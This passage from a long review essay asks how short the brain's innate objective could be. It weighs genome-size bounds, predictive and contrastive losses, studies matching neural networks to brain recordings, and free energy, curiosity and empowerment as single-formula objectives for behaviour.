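Medvid and colleagues' 54 numbers are enough only because their simulator already contains rules for how chemicals spread, cells divide and nerve fibres grow. A real genome also needs something to read it. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) explains that a fertilised egg comes with proteins that read its DNA and packaging that makes some stretches accessible and others not. Physical processes account for much of the rest of development, such as how proteins fold and tissues take shape. Supporters of *developmental systems theory* go further and regard the genome as one inherited resource among several, including the cell, the environment and, in some species, culture.

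If we call everything that turns a genome into a brain the decoder, then the bound should be

K(objective) ≤ length of genome + K(decoder) + a constant

The 775-megabyte figure leaves out whatever decodes the genome, much as the length of a Python program leaves out the Python interpreter. It limits the objective's length only if a human egg growing in a womb serves as the interpreter. Nobody knows how long a program simulating the egg and womb would be, but it could be much longer than the genome.

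Mitchell and Cheney point out that the mother's genome directed the making of the egg's proteins, so most of what is in the egg might not count as extra information. Some extra information remains, because the mother's genome also needed a cell to read it.

But the decoder's information only matters if it affects what the brain finds rewarding, and most of it probably doesn't. The machinery that builds proteins is much the same in yeast as in people, so it can hardly encode a preference for faces. Farmers often transfer embryos from one breed of cattle to mothers of another, and the calves still resemble their genetic parents. So the womb doesn't supply most of the differences between breeds, though it could supply something that all cattle need. The decoder objection rules out a strict proof that the objective is under 775 megabytes, but it gives little reason to think the objective is longer.

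The genome can leave out information that the environment reliably supplies. For example, an innate tendency to look at two dots above a line is useful because babies nearly always have faces around them. What they then learn about faces doesn't lengthen the objective, and neither do the goals they acquire from their culture.

Chance also adds information. Mitchell and Cheney note that genetically identical animals develop differently even in nearly identical surroundings. A complete description of one person's innate objective might therefore include accidental details that are not in the genome, so the bound makes more sense as a limit on what people's innate objectives have in common.

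### How much of the genome is left for the objective

Most genes help to build and run the body. Marblestone told Patel that people share many genes with yeast, and that much of the genome is there just so that we can have cells. Lillicrap and Kording also doubt that most of our 20,000 or so genes carry information for brains, but add that nobody knows how much the noncoding DNA contributes. We can't work out the brain's share by subtracting the body's genes, because the same gene often does several jobs.

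If the objective took up 1% of the 83 megabytes of constrained DNA, it would be equivalent to about 20,000 lines of code, and at 10%, about 200,000. So the size of the genome gives us no reason to prefer a single equation to a list of thousands of drives.

Comparing species also suggests that a genome's total size is a poor guide to the length of the innate objective. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, but we wouldn't expect its innate objective to be 40 times as long. The human genome could have been much larger, so Zador thinks its small size may be an advantage, forcing evolution to find general rules. He may be right, but if selection constrains only about a tenth of our DNA, the genome still has room for more information. The limit may instead be how much useful DNA selection can protect from new mutations.

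### The difference between humans and chimpanzees

Marblestone also said that "a tiny number of genes" separates us from chimpanzees, including those behind the changes in our social instincts and cortex. He gave no figure, and counting genes may miss most of the relevant changes, since many are in the DNA that controls when genes are active. *The evolution of gene regulation in mammalian cerebellum development* draws on three catalogues of noncoding DNA that changed in unusual ways in the human lineage. They list 2,697 regions where the DNA letters changed unusually fast, 10,032 deletions, and 1,581 other fast-evolving regions. Between 11% and 36% of the entries in each catalogue overlap DNA that appears to control genes in the developing cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement.

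Many of these changes may have no effect on behaviour. But if each of the 14,310 entries held 100 bits of useful information, they would total about 180 kilobytes, which is more than the whole 3,000-line program. So the changes could contain a lot of information compared with an objective, even though they are a tiny part of the genome.

Suppose that the relevant difference really is small. Then

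K(human objective) ≤ K(chimpanzee objective) + K(changes) + a constant

This would make the specifically human part short, but chimpanzees might already have a very long objective that we share. We also can't tell from the number of changes whether they affected the objective at all. A very small edit can make a network larger, like changing a 6 to an 8 in the line of code that sets the number of layers. Marblestone leans somewhat towards the view that the cortex already had much of its potential, and that humans gained social instincts that made more use of it.

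### What the bound rules out

The genome can't contain a copy of an adult's wiring, unless that wiring follows from a much shorter rule. It almost certainly can't contain everything an adult knows either. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object, and suggest we may know megabytes about each. At one megabyte per kind, this knowledge would take up 30 gigabytes, nearly 40 times the size of the genome.

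Smaller bodies of knowledge would fit in the genome. Lillicrap and Kording put a person's knowledge of their own language at more than a megabyte, which is a tiny part of the genome's 775 megabytes. So the genome's size doesn't rule out being born knowing English. We know that children aren't born knowing it, because they learn whichever language they hear.

The bound also doesn't determine how the available information is split between the objective, the learning rule and the architecture. Karpathy's 200-line program, which contains all three for a small language model, would be about 8 kilobytes at 40 characters per line. Zador expects much of the brain's share of the genome to go into wiring that makes animals competent at birth. Marblestone expects more of it to go into innate behaviours and reward signals, partly because the hypothalamus and brainstem have more varied cell types than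 the cortex. The genome could hold either a single-equation objective with elaborate wiring or thousands of lines of rewards with a simple, repetitive cortex.

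## Prediction as a single objective for perception and language

The best-developed candidate for a single-equation objective is prediction. The learner guesses a part of its input that it can't see yet, then adjusts itself to guess better next time. Machine-learning researchers call this *self-supervised learning*, because the input itself provides the right answers and nobody has to label them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, get most of their knowledge this way, before any training on how to behave. If a machine can learn grammar and many facts from such a short objective, the brain's objective for perception and language may be equally short.

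### Two one-line loss functions

For next-word prediction, the loss is the *cross-entropy*:

L = −log p(next word | words so far)

The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) uses the example "Better late than". If the next word is "never" and the model gave it a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. If the next word in another sentence is "ladder" and the model gave it a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.00. The average of the two losses is 1.61. Raising e to that power gives the model's *perplexity*, here 5, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words.

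To lower this loss over billions of sentences, a model has to learn a lot about language that isn't in the formula. Antonello and Huth mention parts of speech, topics, and which expressions refer to the same thing.

A network could also learn from pictures by predicting missing pixels, but much of the detail, such as the position of each blade of grass, is of little use. A *contrastive* loss avoids this problem. The network turns each picture into a short list of numbers, and learning makes the lists for two views of the same picture more alike than the lists for different pictures. A common version is

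L = −log [exp(s₀/τ) / (exp(s₀/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₙ/τ))]

where s₀ is the similarity between the two views, s₁ to sₙ are the similarities to n other pictures, and τ sets how much small differences count. Suppose that τ is 0.5, the two views have a similarity of 0.9, and the similarities to two other pictures are 0.1 and −0.2. The fraction is then 0.76 and the loss is 0.27. If the network described every picture identically, the fraction would be one third and the loss 1.10, so the comparison with other pictures prevents that shortcut. As *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* explains, some variants do without the other pictures, but they need another way to stop all the descriptions becoming the same.

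Both formulas are the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which is a word in one and a picture in the other.

Konkle and Alvarez (2022) used a loss of this kind in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*. They made five views of each photograph by cropping, resizing and changing the colours. Their network described each view with 128 numbers, and training moved each description towards the average of the five and away from the descriptions of the 4,096 most recent pictures. The rule for making views adds a few lines to the program and builds in the assumption that an object stays the same when its colour or position shifts a little. An animal could get different views more simply, because objects usually stay in sight from one moment to the next.

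### One learning algorithm across the cortex

A single objective would have to work for hearing and touch as well as vision. Most of the cortex has the same six layers of cells, which makes this plausible, but different areas do different jobs. In *A Model of the Ventral Visual System Based on Temporal Stability*, Wyss, König and Verschure (2006) ask whether the areas are specialised from the start or run the same computation on different inputs at different stages of processing. Each stage of their model had a local memory and learned to keep its output as stable over time as possible. Given continuous natural input, the stages came to resemble the *ventral stream*, the series of visual areas that recognises objects.

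The best-known evidence that an area's input shapes its function comes from rewired ferrets. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound to the auditory cortex. Cells in the ferrets' auditory cortex came to respond to light, and many responded most strongly to lines at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do. In a later experiment, the researchers rewired one side of the brain and taught the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. When a light appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets gave the response they had learned for lights.

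The rewired cortex had a less orderly map of preferred angles than normal visual cortex, and the ferrets saw less fine detail with it. The surgery also took place very early in life and only exchanged one sense for another, so it doesn't show that auditory cortex could have become an area for planning. We also can't infer from it what the shared objective would be. Almost any rule that finds structure in its input might produce cells that prefer lines at certain angles, including Oja's rule, which finds the combination of inputs that varies the most and doesn't involve predicting the future.

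Still, Marblestone and colleagues noted in 2016 that models of the cortex's layers generally agree that it learns mainly by prediction. In the interview with Patel, Marblestone described a very general form of this idea. A standard language model always predicts the next word from the earlier ones. Each area of cortex might instead learn to predict any subset of its inputs from any other subset. It could then fill a gap in the middle of a sentence, predict a sight from a sound, or predict that the heart is about to speed up. If S is the set of known inputs and T is the set to be guessed, the loss is

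L = −log p(x_T | x_S), averaged over random choices of S and T

With only ten inputs, there are 3¹⁰ − 2¹⁰ = 58,025 such problems, because each input can be known, guessed or ignored, and at least one must be guessed. The program barely gets longer, since one extra line can choose the subsets at random.

However, the learning rule and architecture might have to be more complicated. Marblestone points out that a network trained to fill one gap may be unable to fill another. He suggests that the cortex may work out each answer as needed, perhaps by trying many guesses and keeping those that fit the information it already has, but he says that nobody knows what the cortex's loss function is.

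### How well predictive networks match the visual cortex

If the cortex learns by prediction, artificial networks that learn by prediction should resemble it. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) describes two ways to check. In the first, researchers show the same pictures to a network and an animal, then find the weighted sum of the network's activity that best predicts each brain response. They test the result on pictures they left out of the fit. In the second, *representational similarity analysis*, they measure how differently the network responds to each pair of pictures, do the same for the brain, and correlate the two sets of differences.

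Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would not get a perfect score. Researchers estimate the best possible score, the *noise ceiling*, from how well repeated measurements agree.

Early comparisons with the brain favoured networks that learned from human labels. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) reached this conclusion after comparing 37 models with high-level visual cortex in people and monkeys. The result was a difficulty for the prediction hypothesis, because babies don't have a million labelled photographs to learn from.

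The contrastive losses changed the picture. Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream*, found that contrastive networks predicted neural responses in several ventral areas at least as well as the best label-trained networks did. Konkle and Alvarez compared networks with the same architecture and the same photographs. These are the shares of the explainable variation in brain responses that each network accounted for:

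| Pictures | Part of the ventral stream | Contrastive network | Network with labels | Noise ceiling (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight items, five orientations each | Early | 88% | 82% | 0.90 |
| | Middle | 84% | 91% | 0.90 |
| | Late | 94% | 87% | 0.89 |
| 72 everyday objects | Early | 74% | 65% | 0.86 |
| | Middle | 47% | 41% | 0.74 |
| | Late | 32% | 28% | 0.60 |

The contrastive network matched the brain about as well as the one trained with labels, although it was much worse at sorting photographs into categories (37% correct out of 1,000 categories, compared with 59%). So the labels improved categorization but didn't make the network more like a brain. However, both networks left most of the late areas' responses to everyday objects unexplained. Untrained networks matched the early areas surprisingly well, so the architecture must account for some of the match there.

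One objective might also explain why visual areas differ. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports that networks trained on varied photographs without labels developed some units selective for categories such as faces, and that these networks predicted activity in the brain's face areas better than a network trained only on faces did.

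*The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways* examines whether one predictive loss could produce both the ventral stream and the *dorsal stream*, a set of visual areas concerned with movement and location. According to slides from a 2022 talk at BIRS, a mathematical research station in Canada, a network with one pathway became mostly ventral-like when trained to predict upcoming visual input. With two parallel pathways, one became ventral-like and the other dorsal-like. Training the network to categorise actions did not produce this split. The loss could therefore stay short, but the architecture had to include a second pathway.

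In *A single computational objective drives specialization of streams in visual cortex*, Finzi, Margalit and colleagues also found that a network trained on one self-supervised objective matched the streams better than networks trained separately for each stream's supposed job. An extra rule encouraged neighbouring units in their network to respond alike, which would add a line or so to the program.

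### When very different objectives fit equally well

A good match with the brain would be stronger evidence for prediction if models trained on other objectives matched less well. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with recordings from ten people watching three-second videos. The V-JEPA 2 models, which learn by predicting hidden parts of videos, had the highest overall scores. But several other models were close enough to count as equivalent in many brain areas. These included CLIP, which learned to match 400 million pictures with their captions, and a model that learned to work out the three-dimensional layout of a scene.

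On the regression test, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did, so the test could hardly distinguish among them. Höfling and colleagues devised a stricter test based on how brain areas relate to one another. Activity in an early visual area should predict activity in the same area of another person's brain well, but activity in a late area less well. A good model of the early area should do the same. On this test, every model did worse than a real brain, and the V-JEPA models no longer counted as good models of most areas.

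*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) reports that, in some cases, a trained vision model and one with random weights predicted brain responses about equally well but captured different aspects of those responses. An overall score can hide this difference.

These ties weaken the argument that the brain must use a predictive loss because predictive networks resemble it. If a network trained to match images with captions does equally well, the same reasoning would imply that the visual cortex learns from captions. The ties don't favour a long objective either. They suggest that many objectives lead to similar descriptions of the visual world, perhaps because the world has so much structure. This would fit the results of *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025), which compared 594 vision models and 36 language models and found that those with better task performance generally matched brains better.

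The choice of data may matter more than the objective. Höfling and colleagues cite Conwell and colleagues, who found that the variety of a model's training images was the most consistent influence on how well it matched the brain. Höfling and colleagues' own comparison included 26 models with the same architecture that learned different tasks from the same four million indoor scenes. All 26 scored worse than the other models, possibly because indoor scenes aren't varied enough.

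### Language models and the language areas

Researchers have made a similar argument for language. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* compared 32 network architectures, each at 100 stages of training, with recordings of people's brains. Networks that were better at predicting words from context generally matched the brain better. This correlation was 0.77 for magnetic recordings of brain activity and 0.57 for brain scans. Untrained networks also matched the brain, but only slightly.

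Antonello and Huth found an even stronger correlation, 0.847, when they compared 97 ways of representing language with brain scans of five people listening to podcasts. But they also measured how well each representation could be converted into the others, and this correlated with the brain match at 0.864. In a deliberately absurd test, the ability to predict the internal activity of an English-to-German translation program correlated with the brain match at 0.780, although none of the listeners spoke fluent German. Antonello and Huth conclude that good representations of language are useful for many purposes, so we can't infer the brain's purpose from the correlation.

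They also compared the layers of the language model GPT-2 Small with the brain scans. The twelfth and last layer is the best at predicting the next word, but the ninth matched the brain better, and the twelfth explained nothing that the ninth did not. This counts against the idea that the scans mainly reflect next-word predictions. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the brain learns by prediction, because such a brain could still devote most of its activity to grammar and meaning. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compared Mandarin, English and French listeners and similarly found that how surprising each word was did not explain which layers matched the brain best.

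The most influential result now looks much less secure. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT-2 XL accounted for 100% of the explainable variation in one set of brain recordings, and that models that were better at predicting the next word also matched brain activity better. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) found that sentences from the same passage could appear in both the data used to fit the model and the data used to test it. Because brain activity changes slowly, a model can score well on such a test just by treating neighbouring sentences as similar. Their baseline, which did only this, performed about as well as GPT-2 XL or better.

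When Hadidi and colleagues held out whole passages, the baseline's score fell to zero. GPT-2 XL still predicted some brain activity, but among models that take context into account, those that predicted the next word better no longer matched brain activity significantly better. In each of the three datasets, simpler information accounted for more than 80% of what GPT-2 XL explained, mainly the position of words or sentences and the rate of words, plus fixed word meanings in one dataset. Hadidi and colleagues don't extend the conclusion to the whole field, because studies with longer, more natural stories often find that better next-word predictors match brain activity better.

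The training data matter for language too. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compared models that all learned by guessing masked items in a sequence. Those trained on protein sequences had brain scores of at most 0.03, while the worst model trained on text scored 0.23. We would expect this if the objective is short and the content comes from the world, but it also means that the objective alone explains little of the match between the models and the brain.

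A more direct test is whether people's brains predict a word before they hear it. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* reports brain signals related to the next word that appear before the word begins. But neighbouring words are related to each other, so a response to "Better late than" contains information about "never" even if the brain predicts nothing. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* argues that these relationships can explain the signals. Even if the brain does predict the next word, that would not show that it learns by predicting, because it might use predictions to follow speech without learning from its errors.

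### Different loss functions for different areas and ages

Marblestone and colleagues favour a less compact objective. They hypothesise that different brain areas have different loss functions, which change as a child develops. A young brain might first learn about simple visual contrasts and a little later about faces. They accept that unlabelled experience contains a huge amount of information, but see no reason why a generic learner would extract what people need to know in the order they need to know it.

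Suppose a network learns to predict video frames of a million pixels, and the eyes of the person on screen take up 800 of them. A mistake about where the person is looking affects less than 0.1% of the pixels, so the network might lower its loss much more by learning to predict the wallpaper. But a baby has a lot to gain from knowing where its mother is looking.

An innate loss function could direct learning towards such things. Marblestone and colleagues describe work by Ullman and colleagues on teaching a computer to recognise hands without labels. A simple built-in detector picks out things that move other objects, which are often hands. The computer learns from these examples what hands look like and where they are in relation to the body, so it can also recognise hands that are still. The different cues then improve one another, and the computer becomes better at recognising hands than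 the original detector. It can also learn about gaze from the rule that faces are often turned towards hands.

Birds show that evolution can set in advance when such learning happens. Young indigo buntings memorise the pattern of the stars before they leave the nest and later use it to navigate. A nestling that learned only by general-purpose prediction would have little reason to pay special attention to the stars.

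The face-selective units that emerged from contrastive learning are evidence against one version of this hypothesis, because they show that a network can develop such units without a special loss function for faces. But the network learned from a large and varied collection of photographs, and a baby might still need a specialised loss function to learn about faces as early as babies do, or from as little experience. Such a function could make learning much faster even if it didn't change what was eventually learned.

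The objective of the dorsal stream is also disputed. *STSBench* describes work by Mineault and colleagues, who compared networks trained to recognise actions with a network trained to estimate its own motion, and concluded that the dorsal stream is optimised for estimating self-motion. *Diverse Perceptual Representations Across Visual Pathways Emerge from A Single Objective*, however, reports that learning to model how the world changes produces both object recognition and motion recognition. The two views may be compatible, because an area that predicts inner-ear signals from visual input will learn to estimate self-motion while its objective is still prediction.

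Differences between brain areas don't necessarily make the program long. The same formula can teach areas different things if their inputs differ. The program gets longer only if the formulas differ, or if it has to specify when to use each one. If 50 areas each had a different loss function at each of four stages of development, and each function took ten lines, the total would be 2,000 lines, which is in the range Marblestone guesses.

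### The gap between a child's experience and a model's training data

Children need far less language than a language model does, though we might expect them to need as much if the brain's objective were as simple as the model's. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, and many hear fewer. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as much.

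Marblestone suspects that the difference lies partly in the many loss functions he thinks evolution supplied, but the architecture could also be responsible. He mentions work based on the neuroscientist Doris Tsao's ideas, which builds into a vision system the assumption that objects have surfaces and can hide one another, so that the system needs less training.

Or children might learn more from their experience because it includes much more than words. By one common estimate, a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake 12 hours a day has received about 80 terabytes through each eye, similar to the size of Llama 3's training text. But much of that data is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to talk. So if richer experience explains the gap, sight can't be an essential part of that experience.

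The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text. The best entry in 2024 combined next-word prediction with filling gaps in the middle of the text, a small step towards Marblestone's idea of predicting anything from anything. This suggests that an objective can be improved and still be short. That year, no entry trained on both pictures and text beat the organisers' baseline models, so adding pictures is not enough by itself, at least with current methods. Entries that used more computation generally did better. The brain may also go over its experiences repeatedly, and Marblestone and colleagues suggest that replaying memories could help people learn from a single event.

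A network may need only a small amount of data to become somewhat brain-like. *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* reports that language models predict brain activity even after an amount of training that is realistic for a child. But Hadidi and colleagues list this among the studies that split neighbouring sentences between the fitting and test data, so the scores may be inflated.

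The results for vision are more encouraging. Zhuang and colleagues found that contrastive learning produced brain-like representations even from limited, noisy video from cameras worn on children's heads. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University used 61 hours of such video from one child, and the speech in it, to train a network to match words with what the child was seeing. For 22 everyday words, the network picked the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The contrastive loss function would fit on one line, but a two-year-old can do much more with words than match them to pictures.

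The data gap is therefore not a clear argument against a short objective. Engineers have had plenty of readily available text, so they have had little need for loss functions that save data. A young animal can't wait for 15 trillion examples, so evolution would have had more reason to add to the objective if doing so made learning faster.

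## Curiosity, empowerment and free energy as single objectives for behaviour

An animal can't choose what to do from predictions alone. It also needs an objective that makes some outcomes better than others. A child can correctly predict both that cake will taste sweet and that a hot stove will hurt, but the accuracy of those predictions gives the child no reason to prefer the cake.

Three proposals each try to explain behaviour with a single formula that doesn't list particular things to seek or avoid, such as cake or hot stoves. Under the free energy principle, animals act so that their sensations match their expectations. Under theories of curiosity, they act to learn, and under the theory of empowerment, they act to keep their options open.

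### Free energy and the dark room

The free energy principle is the most direct extension of prediction, because it lets an animal reduce its errors by acting as well as by learning. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, hoped that minimising one quantity could explain how animals keep their bodies in working order, how they perceive and learn, and how they choose actions, as *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning* (2025) describes. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) gives the quantity as

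F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

Here o is what the animal senses, s is the hidden cause of the sensation, q(s) is what the animal believes about the cause, and p gives the probabilities in its model of the world. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is never negative. The last term, −ln p(o), is the *surprise*, which is large when the model gives the sensation a low probability.

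Suppose a mouse hears a rustle. Before the rustle, its model put the probability of a nearby cat at 0.2 and of wind alone at 0.8. A cat makes such a rustle 60% of the time and the wind 10% of the time. The rustle therefore had a probability of 0.2, and the surprise is 1.61. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a cat is now 0.6. If the mouse keeps its belief at 0.2, the first term is 0.33 and F is 1.94. If it changes its belief to 0.6, the first term falls to zero and F falls to 1.61. No further change of belief can lower F, but the mouse can still move somewhere quieter, which changes o.

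The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith objects in a recent book that the surest way to keep F low seems to be to sit in a dark, silent room forever. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a 2026 review of a book on the theory, replies that surprise always depends on a particular model, and that models differ between species and individuals.

*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) puts the same reply in symbols. A dark room reduces the variety of an animal's sensations, H[S], but the animal is trying to reduce its average surprise given its own model m, H[S|m]. Each moment in the room would have a surprise of 3.91 for a person if their model gave darkness a probability of 0.02 at any waking moment, but only 0.11 for a bat if its model gave darkness a probability of 0.9. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*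 (2018) also allows that a bat might expect to spend long periods in the dark.

### What the prior expectations cost

This reply works only if some expectations are hard to change through experience. A prisoner kept in a dark cell for a month will come to expect darkness, and an animal hungry for weeks could come to expect hunger. If that made hunger unsurprising, the animal would have no reason to look for food. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* allows for innate expectations that natural selection has supplied, such as an aversion to low blood sugar or dehydration.

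Those expectations contain the same information as a reward function. Any reward r(o) can become an expectation if we set

p(o) = e^r(o) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The surprise is then ln Z − r(o), so reducing surprise is the same as increasing reward. The best reward function for Singh and colleagues' simulated animals had four numbers: −0.05, −0.01, 1.0 and 0.5. As expectations, these become probabilities of 0.15, 0.16, 0.43 and 0.26. There are still four numbers, and in a real animal each would still need a detector for hunger or thirst.

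So "minimise F" is one line, but the program also has to list what the animal innately expects. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), make a similar point about homeostasis, the regulation of things like body temperature and blood sugar. The mechanism is simple and universal, but evolution has to select the variables it regulates, which differ between groups of animals.

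The free energy principle may still shorten the program. In versions where an animal minimises the free energy it expects in future, it has a reason to gather information as well as to reach the states it prefers, so the program might not need a separate term for curiosity. The list of expectations could also be fairly short if it covered only the state of the body. Hunger alone would eventually drive most animals out of a dark room. But a prisoner with plenty of food and water still wants to leave a dark cell, and if boredom is one of the reasons, expectations about the body aren't enough.

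### Curiosity and the noisy television

The simplest formula for curiosity rewards surprise instead of penalising it:

r = −log P̂(s′ | s, a)

P̂ is the learner's estimate of the probability that action a in situation s will lead to situation s′. The standard objection, known as the *noisy television*, is that a learner with this reward would watch random static for ever, because static is always unpredictable.

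*Information gain* avoids the problem by rewarding changes in the learner's estimates:

r = D[new P̂ ‖ old P̂]

Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, in *Merits of Curiosity* (2025), use a simple learner that counts how often each outcome has followed an action, and adds one imaginary observation shared equally among the possible outcomes. If it tosses a fair coin, its rewards are:

| | Reward for surprise | Reward for information gain |
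|---|---|---|
| First toss | 1 bit | 0.19 bits |
| Toss 101, after 50 heads and 50 tails | 1 bit | 0.00007 bits |

The coin is as surprising as ever after a hundred tosses, but the learner has almost nothing left to learn from it.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who works on learning in robots, developed an alternative that takes less computation, called *learning progress*. *The Curious U* (2025) gives it as C ∝ LP, where C is curiosity about an activity and LP is how fast the learner's competence at it is changing. Suppose a child gets 98% right at an old puzzle, 50% at guessing coin tosses and 55% at a new game. A week later, only the score for the new game has changed, rising to 70%, so the child should go on with that game.

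Researchers do not agree on how to calculate learning progress (LP). Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the sign of the change in performance should not matter. If someone changed the rules of the old puzzle, the child's score would drop and LP would be negative, even though the puzzle would be worth trying again.

These formulas can be short because they refer to the learner's errors, whatever those errors are about. A reward for looking at faces needs a face detector, but a reward for learning progress needs only a signal that errors are falling. The drawback is that information gain and learning progress don't depend on whether the knowledge is useful, so someone could make steady progress for months by memorising a telephone directory.

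### How people explore

People seem to notice their own learning progress. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues let people choose freely among learning activities and found evidence that they take account of both their progress and how often they are right. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (2022), people stayed longer with things they were learning more about, and chose what to look at next by how much they expected to learn and how new it looked.

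But people may be more vulnerable to noisy televisions than an ideal learner would be. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues tested this in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025), using a maze of 61 images. Participants moved between images by clicking one of three discs. Six images formed a path to a reward, and two were traps that led back towards the start. At the fourth image on the path, one disc led to a random image from a set of 50. At each of those 50, one disc always led back to the path, and the other two led to more random images.

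The researchers told participants that there were three rewards, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and asked them to find a reward five times. Each participant could actually find only one of the three. The analysis covered 57 of the 63 people recruited. Participants who had found the 2-franc reward had good reason to look for a better one. However, they searched just as long in the last round as in the second, whereas a learner seeking information would have lost interest in the random images. Even some people who had found the 4-franc reward kept exploring the random images.

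The model that best predicted people's choices rewarded *novelty*, −log p(s), where p(s) is roughly how often the person has visited image s. An image that comes up once in 100 steps has a novelty of 4.6, and one that comes up once in ten has 2.3. Each of the 50 random images came up rarely, so they remained novel even after people understood how that part of the maze worked. The model predicted over 60% of choices in the last round, compared with 33% by chance. However, it had about 30 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues regard it as a summary of the data, without claiming that it describes what people's brains compute.

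*Novelty is not surprise* (2021) reports that novelty also explained people's choices best in an earlier maze without random images, but suggests that people might seek uncertainty instead if their task were to draw an accurate map. The choice of maze matters too. Gruaz and colleagues simulated learners with six kinds of intrinsic reward in 135 types of environment. Information gain was generally best for discovering every place and learning how the places connect, while novelty was best for visiting all places equally often. An equal mixture of the two came close to the best performance on all three measures:

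r = ½ × information gain + ½ × novelty

The program for the brain's curiosity could fit on a few lines even if that curiosity combines several formulas, as the conflicting experiments might suggest.

### Empowerment in a small grid

Curiosity explains why an animal would explore but not why it would look after itself. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), looked for a reward that would help any animal survive. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium time to go to more places, that status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and that money gives a person more options. Each increases what the individual could do next. They defined *empowerment* as

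E = max I(A; S′)

where A is a sequence of n actions, S′ is what the agent senses afterwards, and I is the number of bits that S′ carries about A. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing A. If each sequence of actions has a certain outcome, E is just log₂ of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about.

Take a 5 × 5 grid in which an agent can sense its position. At each step it can stay where it is or move to one of the four neighbouring cells, and if it walks into a wall it doesn't move.

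| Steps allowed | Corner | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 5 cells, 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits |
| 4 | 15 cells, 3.91 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |
| 8 | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |

An agent that maximises empowerment over one, two or four steps therefore leaves the corner for the centre. Over eight steps it has no reason to move, because it can reach every cell from either the corner or the centre. The program has to specify how many steps ahead the agent looks, and this choice can change the agent's behaviour.

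Empowerment is low when an agent can reach many places but can't control which one it reaches. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) gives the example of slippery ice, where the agent can't choose where it ends up. Death reduces empowerment to zero because no action then makes any difference, so the same formula can explain why an animal avoids predators.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues put a box in an infinite grid and gave the agent five steps. Without the box, the agent's empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. With a box it could push, its empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, but only if it could sense where the box was. So the innate circuits would need some way to determine which sensations count as different outcomes, and that could add to the program.

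### Why empowerment is hard to calculate

The calculation above assumes that the agent already knows what its actions will do. Gruaz and colleagues also simulated agents that had to estimate empowerment as they learned. These agents assumed that in an unfamiliar place every action was equally likely to lead anywhere. Their choice of action would then make no difference, so they estimated the place's empowerment as zero. They mostly stayed in areas they already knew and explored poorly. Agents given a correct model of the whole environment spent most of their time in the room with the most exits.

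The number of possible action sequences is another difficulty. With five actions per step, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly 9.8 million sequences of ten. Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues looked for a faster method in *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* because the calculation requires so much computation. An animal would have to approximate it.

The formula can also count the wrong things as power. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, gives two examples in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). A mirror makes many of an agent's actions visible to it, so standing in front of one can increase the information those actions carry into its senses. Some sequence of keystrokes would give any of us control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so the formula counts the money as nearly within reach, even though nobody can work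 out the sequence. Cannell suggests measuring how actions affect the world instead of the senses, and counting only actions the agent could realistically find.

### Whether people seek empowerment

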